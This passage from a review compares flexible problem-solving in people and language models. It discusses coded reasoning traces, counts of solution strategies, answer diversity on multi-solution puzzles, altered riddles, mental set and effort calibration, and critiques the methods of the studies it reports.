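The adjustment for length is small for most traces. The median across all traces in the comparison was 368 words. A typical recording of a person had 326 words, so a score of 2 becomes 2.04. A typical model trace had 475 words, so a score of 2 becomes 1.92.

The comparison between people and models uses much less data than the headline figure suggests, because the two groups shared only 30 problems. Ten were story problems with a definite answer. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, for example when a close friend is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer messages. The other ten were case analyses of complicated situations with unclear goals. The people produced 1,346 traces on these problems and 15 models produced 450, one per model for each problem. All 15 models had 70 billion parameters or fewer,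 so they were far from the strongest available in 2026.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, where 25 of the 28 scored higher. Only two scored higher in people's traces, and both are ways of controlling one's thinking. They are awareness of the situation, including other people in it, and awareness of one's own knowledge and ability. On the problem about the friend, one person talked about why slow replies hurt, while a model analysed the situation from the outside.

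People's lower scores don't necessarily mean that they reason less thoroughly. They may leave practised steps unsaid, as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts, while a model may write them down. This makes the two exceptions more interesting, since people mentioned these elements more often despite saying less about almost everything else.

Right and wrong answers also differed in what their traces contained. These are the average adjusted scores for the elements that are closest to flexibility:

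| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Working backward | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

Models' traces contained much less checking and backtracking when their answers were wrong, while people backtracked about as much whether they were right or wrong. When people were wrong, they talked more about their own limits, and some said that they weren't good at this type of problem. Their reasoning also became less coherent, whereas the models' text was almost as coherent for wrong answers as for right ones. A model's wrong answer is therefore harder to detect from its reasoning than a person's.

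These differences don't show that checking made the models succeed. A model may write fewer checks on problems it can't check, and those may also be the problems it gets wrong. Similarly, the people who talked about their limits may have done so because they were already stuck.

The groups differed most clearly when problems became less well-defined. The next table shows how average scores changed between the story problems and the case analyses.

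| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Managing goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Awareness of own knowledge and ability | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Judging overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Checking a step | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Backtracking | −0.01 | −0.17 |

People monitored their thinking about as much on the case analyses as on the story problems, while models monitored theirs much less on the case analyses. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify, and so check less when there is nothing to recalculate. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Models also checked more than people overall, so their checking had more room to decrease.

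None of these scores measures flexibility as defined here. A trace can get the top score for choosing an approach even if the solver considers two methods and picks the worse one. Two traces can have the same scores for all 28 elements and use different strategies, or have different scores and use the same strategy. The coding shows whether a solver appears to be thinking about its method, but a researcher would have to identify the methods themselves to know how many the solver has.

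### How far to trust language models as coders

Both large studies used language models to interpret the traces because people would take too long. Wurgaft and colleagues had two people code the same 50 attempts at the Game of 24, which took them more than eight hours each on average. At that rate, one person would need 816 hours to code all 4,947 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74.

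All seven language models tested agreed with the two human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. The best models usually coded the main path to the solution correctly, which is enough to show whether someone ever tried division. Their coding is less trustworthy for measuring rarer events, such as working backward, because a few mistakes can change the result.

Li and colleagues developed their instructions for GPT-4.1 on recordings of 18 people, which two human annotators had already scored. The annotators then reviewed the model's work over several rounds, which should have removed obvious mistakes. But the instructions were repeatedly improved on the same recordings, so this process did not independently test how well they work on new ones. In a different task, two people and GPT-4.1 looked for the same 28 elements in research papers and agreed only moderately.

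Barez and colleagues' own work shows how much such errors can matter. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and it labelled 21.7% as making claims that depended on the chains being faithful. But a person who classified a random sample of 100 of these papers left out 10 that GPT-4o had put in this category. The true share could therefore be much lower.

Coding mistakes by GPT-4.1 are a greater problem for comparing people and models if they differ between the two groups. If it makes the same mistakes on every trace, the comparison may still be roughly right. A model often writes "let me check that" before it checks something, while a person may just pause and say "no, wait". If GPT-4.1 recognises the first more easily, it will find more checking in models even where both groups check equally often. Researchers could test for this by hand-coding a sample of traces from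 each group and seeing whether GPT-4.1 misses more in one than in the other.

### Telling models how successful traces proceed

To test whether their coding could help models solve problems, Li and colleagues also looked at the order in which elements appeared in the larger set of model traces. On problems that asked for a diagnosis and a solution, 45% of traces began by reasoning forward from the given facts. Successful traces were more likely to begin by picking out which facts mattered. The physics PhD students in Chi and colleagues' study similarly looked past the objects in a problem to the law behind it.

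The researchers identified a typical successful order of steps for each type of problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned it into written instructions. For a dilemma, the steps were to identify the conflicting values, think of several ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out where each would lead. Fifteen models tried 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without these instructions.

| Group of five models | Change on all problem types | Change on ill-structured problems |
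|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, where their accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points. The weakest models lost accuracy overall, perhaps because they could not follow a long plan and solve a problem at the same time. They gained slightly on average on ill-structured problems, though one of the five gained 21.3 points and another lost 15.3.

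Li and colleagues conclude that capable models can reason in ways they don't use unprompted. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Phi-4 could follow strategies it rarely chose by itself. But the instructions for dilemmas were more than 1,200 words long and contained a lot of practical advice. To find out whether the order of the steps matters, researchers would need to compare these instructions with equally detailed ones that order the steps differently.

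The scoring also leaves some doubt about the size of the gains. Most ill-structured problems have no single right answer, so GPT-4.1 judged each response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may therefore have raised scores partly by making the answers more like Claude's. People could judge a sample of the answers, without knowing which were written with the instructions, to see how much of the gain remains.

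## How many ways of solving a problem people and models find

To count the strategies a solver knows, researchers need a rule for deciding when two solutions use different strategies. Comparing their text is not enough. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three correct solutions to one mathematics problem. Solutions A and B both use the discriminant of a quadratic equation but arrange the algebra differently. Solution C uses another method, but its notation looks like B's. A and B are further apart than B and C on common measures of textual difference.

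People are better at judging whether two solutions use the same approach, though they don't always agree. Lee and colleagues gave 80 pairs of correct solutions to annotators with engineering-related degrees. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. The language model GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85%. Any count of strategies therefore contains some error, whether people or models classify the solutions.

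### Counting the strategies for one problem

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count two solutions as different strategies only if they differ in the decisive step, which is also the definition used here. One of their problems is to find how many different towers eight cubes high a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, with one cube always left over.

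One strategy is to imagine putting the leftover cube on top. Each eight-cube tower then becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and removing the top cube gives the tower back. The number of towers therefore equals the number of nine-cube arrangements:

9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260

Here 9! means 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1, and the divisions are needed because cubes of the same colour are interchangeable.

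Another strategy is to sort the towers by the colour of the leftover cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, which again makes 1,260. The decisive step is splitting the towers into cases, which the other strategy avoids.

GPT-5.4 gave a solution that is harder to classify. It started from all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that use too many cubes of some colour. Yang and colleagues, in their notes for this problem, treat such solutions as a version of splitting into cases. But one could argue that counting everything and removing the impossible towers is a decisive step of its own, in which case the problem would have three strategies instead of two.

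### Eighty competition problems

Yang and colleagues took 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions and collected the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. Human coders sorted the solutions into 217 strategies, or about 2.7 per problem. Two people separately coded 30 problems and agreed 93% of the time about which strategies were present.

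Four models then tried every problem twice. One prompt asked for a single solution, and the other asked for "multiple distinct strategies" and explained what counts as distinct. Two language models compared each strategy with the human ones for the same problem, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed.

| Model | Right answers out of 80 (single solution) | Valid strategies (multiple solutions) | Of these, in the human set | Of these, new |
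|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The four models' accuracy ranged only from 95% to 100%, but the number of strategies they found varied much more. All four found fewer than the 217 strategies in the human set. Gemini answered every problem correctly but found only 69% of the human strategies.

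Some models found the same new strategies, so the four together produced 50 new ones, not 89. They also found 175 of the 217 human strategies, for a total of 225. Each model alone found fewer strategies than the human set contains, but the four combined found slightly more.

Together, the models found 36 of the 37 human strategies in algebra but only 38 of the 53 in geometry. Of the 50 new strategies, 36 were for counting or probability problems.

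In one of these problems, Jerry starts at 0 on a number line and tosses a coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. The task is to find the probability that he reaches 4 at some point. The four human strategies all count the successful sequences directly, for example by sorting them by the number of heads. Gemini used the *reflection principle* instead. If a sequence reaches 4 but ends below it, swapping heads and tails after the first time it reaches 4 gives a sequence that ends equally far above 4, and the same swap turns it back. Since 9 sequences end above 4, another 9 reach 4 and end below it. A further 28 end exactly on 4, so 46 of the 256 sequences are successful, a probability of 23/128.

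Mathematicians have long known the reflection principle. It counts as new only because it was missing from the human solutions Yang and colleagues had collected, and they acknowledge that this is true of the new strategies in general. The human set is incomplete, and a larger one would probably contain some of the 50 new strategies.

The counts could also overstate how flexible models are. The problems and many of their solutions are public, so a model may have reproduced strategies from its training text. Those strategies would still be part of its repertoire, but the test would then be weak evidence that the model can find several strategies for an unfamiliar problem.

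The prompt asked for multiple strategies but not for as many as possible. A model that usually stops after two would fall short of the human average of 2.7 even if it could produce more. The count also includes only valid solutions, so it depends partly on how well a model carries out its strategies, and a mistake in the algebra can remove a strategy from the count. Claude solved seven fewer problems when it had to give several solutions, although one correct solution was enough for a problem to count as solved.

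Coding errors add further uncertainty. When people checked a sample of strategies on which the two coding models had agreed, they chose a different label for about 15%. Such errors could raise or lower a model's total, because a coder can count one strategy as two or two as one. They matter more for the difference between DeepSeek and GPT, which is only one strategy, than for the large difference between Gemini and Claude.

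### What repeated runs add

A single response may omit a strategy that the model could produce. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the multiple-strategy prompt twice more on 20 of the problems, for which the human set has 55 strategies.

| Model | Strategies after one run | After two | After three | Human strategies found after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 52 | 54 | 39 of 55 |
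| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 43 | 46 | 38 of 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 42 | 44 | 35 of 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 30 of 55 |

The four models' separate totals add up to 144 strategies after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. Yang and colleagues call these figures a union, but a strategy that two models found counts twice.

The second run added 23 strategies to this sum and the third added 10, so one run underestimates what a model can produce. After one run, DeepSeek had found 28 human strategies to Gemini's 35, but after three runs it was only one behind. The gains shrank for most models, though Claude gained more from its third run than from its second. Three runs on 20 problems are too few to show how many strategies any model would eventually find.

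Models may show less variety when nobody asks for it. Lee and colleagues took sets of 16 correct solutions from a small model, using problems with at least three known approaches. Each set contained an average of 2.3 approaches, which fell to 1.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning. This is closer to measuring what the model tends to do, while Yang and colleagues' prompt tests what a model can do when asked.

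### One person or a whole community

Yang and colleagues compared the 217 human strategies, which came from a community, with one response from one model. They didn't test individual people, so nobody knows how many of these strategies any one member of the community could have produced. Their result therefore doesn't show that a person has a wider repertoire than a model.

In *Mathematical creativity in generally gifted and mathematically excelling adolescents*, Leikin and Lev (2012) call the solutions one person produces an individual solution space, and those a group produces a collective solution space. They note that the collective space is usually broader and report data showing by how much.

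Israeli students in their last two years of school were asked to solve five problems in as many ways as possible. In one problem, a woman divides 80 litres of jam equally among some jars. She then empties four of the jars into the rest, and each remaining jar gains a quarter of what it held. How many jars were there at first? One way to solve this is to write an equation for the number of jars. Another is to notice that the jam from four jars added a quarter to all the others, so there must have been 16 others and 20 jars in total.

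| Problem | Students | Average number of solutions per student | Kinds of solution the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | 6 gifted students | 1.8 | 4 |
| Jam | 27 in advanced classes | 0.7 | 4 |
| Jam | 18 in regular classes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Geometry | 6 gifted students | 2.2 | 5 |
| Geometry | 27 in advanced classes | 1.3 | 5 |
| Geometry | 18 in regular classes | 1.0 | 2 |

No student found more than two solutions to the jam problem, and 16 of the 27 students in advanced classes found none. Yet together those 27 students found as many kinds of solution as the gifted group. Someone who saw only the 27 students' combined solutions might greatly overestimate how versatile each student was.

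In Yang and colleagues' study, the models averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 valid strategies per problem. These figures can't be compared directly with the gifted students' averages, which look similar, because the problems were different and the students had only an hour and a half for all five. Some of the students' solutions also differ only slightly, and Yang and colleagues would have merged them. Leikin and Lev's data do show that a gap like the one between the models and the human set can appear between individual people and their own group. To compare individuals fairly, researchers would have to give people and models the same problems with the same request for several strategies.

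### Which of several right answers people and models choose

In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) measured variety differently. They wrote 270 puzzles, each with three to eight correct answers, and looked at which of these answers people and models gave. The study included 521 people and three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

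The puzzles were of five types. One was the Game of 24, with numbers that allow several solutions. In the others, the solver had to find a shortest path through a maze, place rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, pick a Minesweeper cell that must be safe or must hold a mine, or find a cell in a small Sudoku where a given digit is allowed.

The main comparison used 100 of the puzzles. Each of 104 people tried every puzzle, giving one answer to each, while each model answered every puzzle 100 times. Wang and colleagues ignored wrong answers and calculated how evenly the right ones were spread, using *normalised entropy*:

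normalised entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Here k is the number of correct answers the puzzle has, and p₁ to pₖ are the shares of responses that match each one. An answer with no responses adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if every response is the same and 1 if the responses are spread evenly across the k answers.

Suppose a puzzle has four correct answers, so log₂ k = 2. If each gets 25% of the responses, the part in brackets is 4 × 0.25 × (−2) = −2, and the normalised entropy is 2/2 = 1. If one answer gets 97% and the others get 1% each, the normalised entropy is (0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.644) / 2, or about 0.12. If two answers get 50% each, it is 0.5.

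| Puzzle type | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People's answers were more varied than the models' on every type of puzzle. The difference was small for Gemini in the Game of 24 and largest for GPT in Sudoku, where GPT chose the same cell almost every time.

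The instructions may account for some of this. The models' prompt ended by asking for the first correct answer that comes to mind, while people's puzzle instructions stated only that one correct answer was enough. People could also try again after a mistake, and a second attempt may lead to a different answer from the one they would have given first. But neither asking the models to answer as a human participant would nor raising their reasoning effort consistently made their answers more varied.

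This study also compares a crowd with repeated runs of one system. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has four correct answers, and 100 people each look for a suitable cell starting from their favourite corner. If 25 people prefer each corner, and each corner leads to a different answer, the group's normalised entropy would be 1. Yet each person would give the same answer every time, and so would score 0 alone. Wang and colleagues never gave one person the same puzzle many times, so they can't tell whether individuals vary their answers or only differ from one another. Such an experiment would be hard to run because people remember their previous answers, while a model can start afresh.

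### What changes the answers

Other experiments in the study changed how a puzzle looked, or what came before it, without changing its correct answers. In one, Wang and colleagues outlined some cells of a Sudoku or Minesweeper board in gold. The outlined cells included about half of the correct answers and an equal number of wrong ones. Each correct answer was outlined in one of two versions, so if the outlines had no effect, outlined cells would have received 50% of the correct responses on average. The outlined cells received 73% of people's correct responses and 99% to 100% of the models'.

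More than 99% of the models' answers in these experiments were valid, so the models were choosing correct cells from among the outlined ones rather than picking any outlined cell. GPT readily gave other answers when the outlines changed, so its near-zero entropy on Sudoku is evidence that it strongly preferred one answer, not that it could find only one.

Flipping the board had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues showed each board in its original form, flipped left to right, flipped top to bottom, and flipped both ways. They translated the answers back to the original board and calculated what share of responses would have to change for the two sets of answers to match. This share averaged 21% for people, 68% for Gemini, 80% for Claude and 92% for GPT. The change was statistically clear in 6 of 30 comparisons for people and in 28 of 30 for each model.

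A solver that checks cells in reading order and takes the first correct one would behave much like the models. Flipping the board top to bottom would change which correct cell it reached first, while flipping it left to right would matter only if the first row with a correct cell had more than one. In Minesweeper, the top-to-bottom flip did affect all three models more. But reading order is only one possible explanation, and in Sudoku both flips changed the models' answers a lot.

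People were more sensitive to what they had just done. Wang and colleagues measured how much knowing someone's answer to one puzzle helps to predict their answer to the next, a quantity called mutual information. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The mutual information was 0.52 bits when the earlier puzzle was a disguised version of the later one and 0.40 bits when the two were unrelated. The link between unrelated puzzles was statistically detectable for all ten puzzles they tested.

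This suggests that people have personal habits, such as looking at the top of the board first. If they do, some of the variety in the crowd's answers comes from differences between people rather than from each person varying their answers. People may instead keep looking near the place they last chose, which would be a temporary influence rather than a habit.

For the models, mutual information was at most 0.15 bits. The figure has to be low if a model almost always gives the same answer to a puzzle, because there is little variation for its earlier answer to predict. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the models have weaker habits.

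A puzzle that could be solved by only one rule had no clear effect on which answer people or models gave to the next puzzle, even when one of the next puzzle's answers fitted the same rule. This differs from Luchins's water-jar results, perhaps because his participants practised on five problems and people here saw only one example.

### Different answers from the same method

Wang and colleagues suggest that people and models use different strategies on these puzzles, but their data don't establish this, because they sorted responses by answer and not by how the solver reached it. The University of Haifa's *creativity in mathematics and task types* separates tasks that ask for several strategies for one problem from tasks with several possible outcomes. The cube problem is the first kind, since both strategies give 1,260. The Sudoku puzzles are the second kind, and a single procedure can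 produce all their answers. Someone who checks each cell against its row, column and box will find one answer when starting at the top and perhaps another when starting at the bottom, using the same decisive step both times.

Answers can still give clues about methods. In the Game of 24, people tended to avoid solutions that need division, which is consistent with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that many people never try to divide. Solutions with division were more typical of Gemini than of people. In the mazes, people and all three models preferred paths with fewer turns. But two players who avoid division may search for solutions quite differently.

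## Whether people and models fit the strategy to the problem

Problems that look alike often need the same method, so a solver who chooses a strategy by appearance will usually do well. To find out how a solver chooses, researchers need problems that look familiar but require a different method.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues made such problems by removing the trick from 30 riddles, including the one about the cowboy. In another riddle, the solver must choose the largest of circle, square and triangle. The answer is "triangle", because it has the most letters. In the altered version, the choices are a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle.

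Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each and explained each answer in one sentence. The 100 people each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper. Coders judged whether each answer was right, and whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. A language model coded the models' answers, and two people coded the human ones.

| | Originals: right | Originals: used a trick | Altered: right | Altered: used a trick |
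|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 63.3% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 82.7% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% |

The columns on tricks are better evidence of strategy selection, because a solver can choose the right approach and still get the answer wrong. People used a trick 52 percentage points more often when the riddle had one than when it did not. The difference was 33 points for the average model and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini adjusted its approach more than people did, so not all language models share this failure.

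The error analysis is weak evidence for Fascendini and colleagues' conclusion that models make more mistakes of reasoning, because its percentages for models and people aren't comparable. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used an unnecessary trick. Of people's wrong answers to the originals, 57.6% took the question literally, and the rest used a trick that didn't work. An altered riddle is hard to get wrong without using a trick, since few solvers who compare the three shapes literally will miss the large rectangle. But an original riddle can go wrong through either a literal reading or the wrong trick.

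The researchers had the models complete the original riddles from memory. When a model recalled a riddle one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the originals almost word for word, more than any other model, and Claude did worst on the altered versions while Gemini did best. Remembering a riddle can lead a model to the wrong strategy, but it doesn't always.

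The researchers discarded the eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so they compared models that knew many of the original riddles with people who didn't. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also blurt out "the horse" when the cowboy leaves on Monday.

### Whether the models were correcting a misquotation

The altered cowboy riddle still ends by asking how this is possible, even though nothing in it is strange. So a model might guess that the user has misremembered a famous riddle and answer the original. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting unexpected answers that fit the altered text, such as that the cowboy's horse is named after a day of the week.

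*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the misquotation explanation directly with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems. Assuring them that the problem was correct and asking them to read it literally reduced the gap only to 47 points. This helped some models more, raising the score of OpenAI's o1 from 30% to 41%. Misquotation therefore seems to explain a small part of the failure, at least in models from early 2025.

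### Whether longer reasoning helps

Models were asked for short answers in the riddle study, so they might do better if they reasoned at length. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with extended thinking off and on, using 80 altered versions of famous puzzles. The alterations made most of the puzzles very easy.

| Model | Right with thinking off | Right with thinking on |
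|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |

One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits that are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. When Qwen3-32B made such errors, it had usually interpreted the altered puzzle correctly at first and then reverted to the familiar one. According to a language model that judged the traces, the opening paragraphs of its reasoning reflected the altered conditions in 96% of attempts.

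Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the opposite pattern on 149 altered puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% and GPT-4o 30%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48%. Each pair compares different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the gaps. Jang and colleagues' comparison is fairer where it switches thinking on and off within the same model, although the models tested that way are now old.

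The riddle study leaves a similar doubt about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done better if its default settings let it reason before answering. That would not fully explain its result, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on default settings and still used tricks on 63% of the altered riddles.

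### Trick questions and newer models

In 2026 several researchers studied a question that needs no knowledge of riddles. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question twenty times, and it was wrong every time. When the prompt made the model describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. The model could evidently answer the question, but the short distance led it to treat the question as one about convenience.

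*The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives more direct evidence of this. The researchers measured how strongly seven models favoured each answer before the models wrote any reasoning, and six favoured walking. They then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a real option. The preference for driving grew with distance along a similar S-shaped curve for both trips. The need to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, but a solver who understood that need would ignore the distance.

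*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 questions that seem to call for a calculation but describe something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of these traps, while GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. On another 21.7%, GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem but still answered as if the plan would work, so noticing that a method doesn't fit isn't always enough to make a model abandon it.

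These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 common-sense questions, some of them trick questions, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and a group of nine people scored 83.7%. With so few people, this difference means little. At least one model from 2026 can handle such questions about as well as people.

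### Mental set in models

A habit can come from years of experience or from a few minutes of practice, as in Luchins's water-jar experiments. Most tests of models concern habits from training. In 2023, Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested models on puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect, in which players sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues seem to fit more than one. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) cites that study as evidence that models persist with familiar associations, and looks for the same tendency in models that read images.

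Alam showed 14 models the final positions of four games, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four, and asked who had won or lost. Half the prompts gave the usual rule, and the others reversed it, so that a player who got three in a row lost. Accuracy was 67.1% with the usual rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones, close to the 50% that guessing between two players would give. The boards were identical under both rules, so difficulty reading them can't explain the drop.

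The words "winner" and "loser" caused much of the drop in accuracy under reversed rules. When Alam replaced them with the invented labels KAP and POM, accuracy was 65.4% with the usual rules and 63.1% with the reversed ones. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy with the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. With the ordinary wording, a chain of thought raised both scores but left an 11-point gap between them. Training a model on one rule made it worse at the opposite rule, while training it on both improved its performance on both.

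This tests fixation but only partly tests flexibility, because the model doesn't have to discover that its usual approach is wrong. The prompt states the new rule, as in the card-sorting task where the experimenter announces the change.

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to create a habit in GPT-4o and two Llama models through practice. In a problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the solver can ignore the 7s and just add 5 and 9, but 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? has no such shortcut. Practice had no effect on the number of steps the models took. If it had created a mental set, models that first saw problems without the shortcut should have missed it more often.

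The experiment is too weak to show that models are unaffected by practice. It used six problems of each type, and three of the twelve printed answers are wrong. For example, the paper gives 15 instead of 19 for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3. If the researchers marked the models against these answers, a perfect solver would have scored 4/6 on the shortcut problems and 5/6 on the long ones. GPT-4o got these scores when it wrote out its reasoning, so it may have solved every problem.

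*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) offers a better test of switching. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Each model worked through 90 scheduling requests using three groups of interchangeable tools, with only one group reliable at a time. The reliable group changed at set points without warning, but a failed tool returned an error message.

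When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. GPT-5.5 succeeded by calling several groups at once, and only a quarter of its calls went to the one that worked. This hedge is sensible if extra calls carry no penalty, but it is not the same as learning which tool to use.

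Ye's main score penalises hedging by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. A model that sends half its calls to the reliable group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. When prompted to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure, it averaged 0.86. The same prompt raised DeepSeek's score from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's only from 0.13 to 0.15. The two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, could switch well but didn't do so without the instruction.

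### Following a strategy and choosing one

Zhang and colleagues' puzzles about liars show what choosing between strategies can involve. In one puzzle, A says that if C tells the truth, then B lies. B says that A tells the truth if and only if C lies. C says that A tells the truth.

One strategy is to suppose that C lies. Then A must lie too, but A's statement would be true, because it only covers the case where C tells the truth. This is a contradiction, so C tells the truth, and so does A. It follows from A's statement that B lies. Another strategy is to reason step by step from the statements themselves. C's statement means that A and C are of the same type. B says they are different, so B lies. That makes A's statement true, so A and C both tell the truth.

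Like Phi-4, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 preferred supposition and used it in 64% of its answers when the prompt named no strategy. It too could follow other strategies on request, though not reliably. When asked to build a chain, it did so in 53% of its answers, compared with 11% otherwise.

The choice made little difference to average accuracy. Phi-4 solved between 45% and 49% of the puzzles with each of the four strategy prompts, about the same as when it was free to choose. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model can't pick the best strategy for each puzzle, since at least one of the four prompts succeeded on 83% of them. But the extra attempts alone could be enough to explain that figure. If the four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on

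1 − 0.549 × 0.510 × 0.529 × 0.526 = 92%

of the puzzles, even if the strategy made no difference to which ones the model solved. Each number in the product is the failure rate for one prompt. Real attempts are not independent, because some puzzles are hard with any strategy, so the true figure would be lower. The researchers could measure it by running the ordinary prompt four times.

They also tried to choose among the four answers without knowing which was right. Taking the most common answer raised Phi-4's accuracy to 55%. For the DeepSeek model, checking the reasoning behind each answer raised accuracy from 63% to 74%. Both methods run every strategy and pick an answer afterwards, so they need at least four times as much computation as choosing a suitable strategy at the start. On a second set of puzzles, about which person lives in which house, the best method raised accuracy by only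 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Matching effort to difficulty

A solver also has to decide how long to think. Reasoning models do this reasonably well on average. De Varda and colleagues found that the models write more on problems that take people longer. Problems that look harder than they are give a stricter test. Jang and colleagues limited how much Qwen3-32B could write when solving competition mathematics problems and 34 modified versions of such problems, each with an added condition that changed the solution.

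| Limit on thinking (tokens) | Altered problems right | Original problems right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 57% |
| No added limit | 30% | 73% |

No fixed limit works well for both sets. To do well on both, the model would have to recognise which problems need little thought, and its results without a limit suggest that it often didn't.

Larger models may be more prone to this. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that limiting answer length greatly improved large models' performance on problems with straightforward solutions but made little difference for small models. The benefit was greatest in mathematics and science.

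Telling a model not to think often fails. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions with this instruction. They followed it least on science, technology and mathematics questions, where between 0.3% and 36.4% of their answers came without reasoning. They were also most accurate on these questions. They may have reasoned where they least needed to, but the reasoning may also be why they got the answers right.

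## Performance on problems with no known routine

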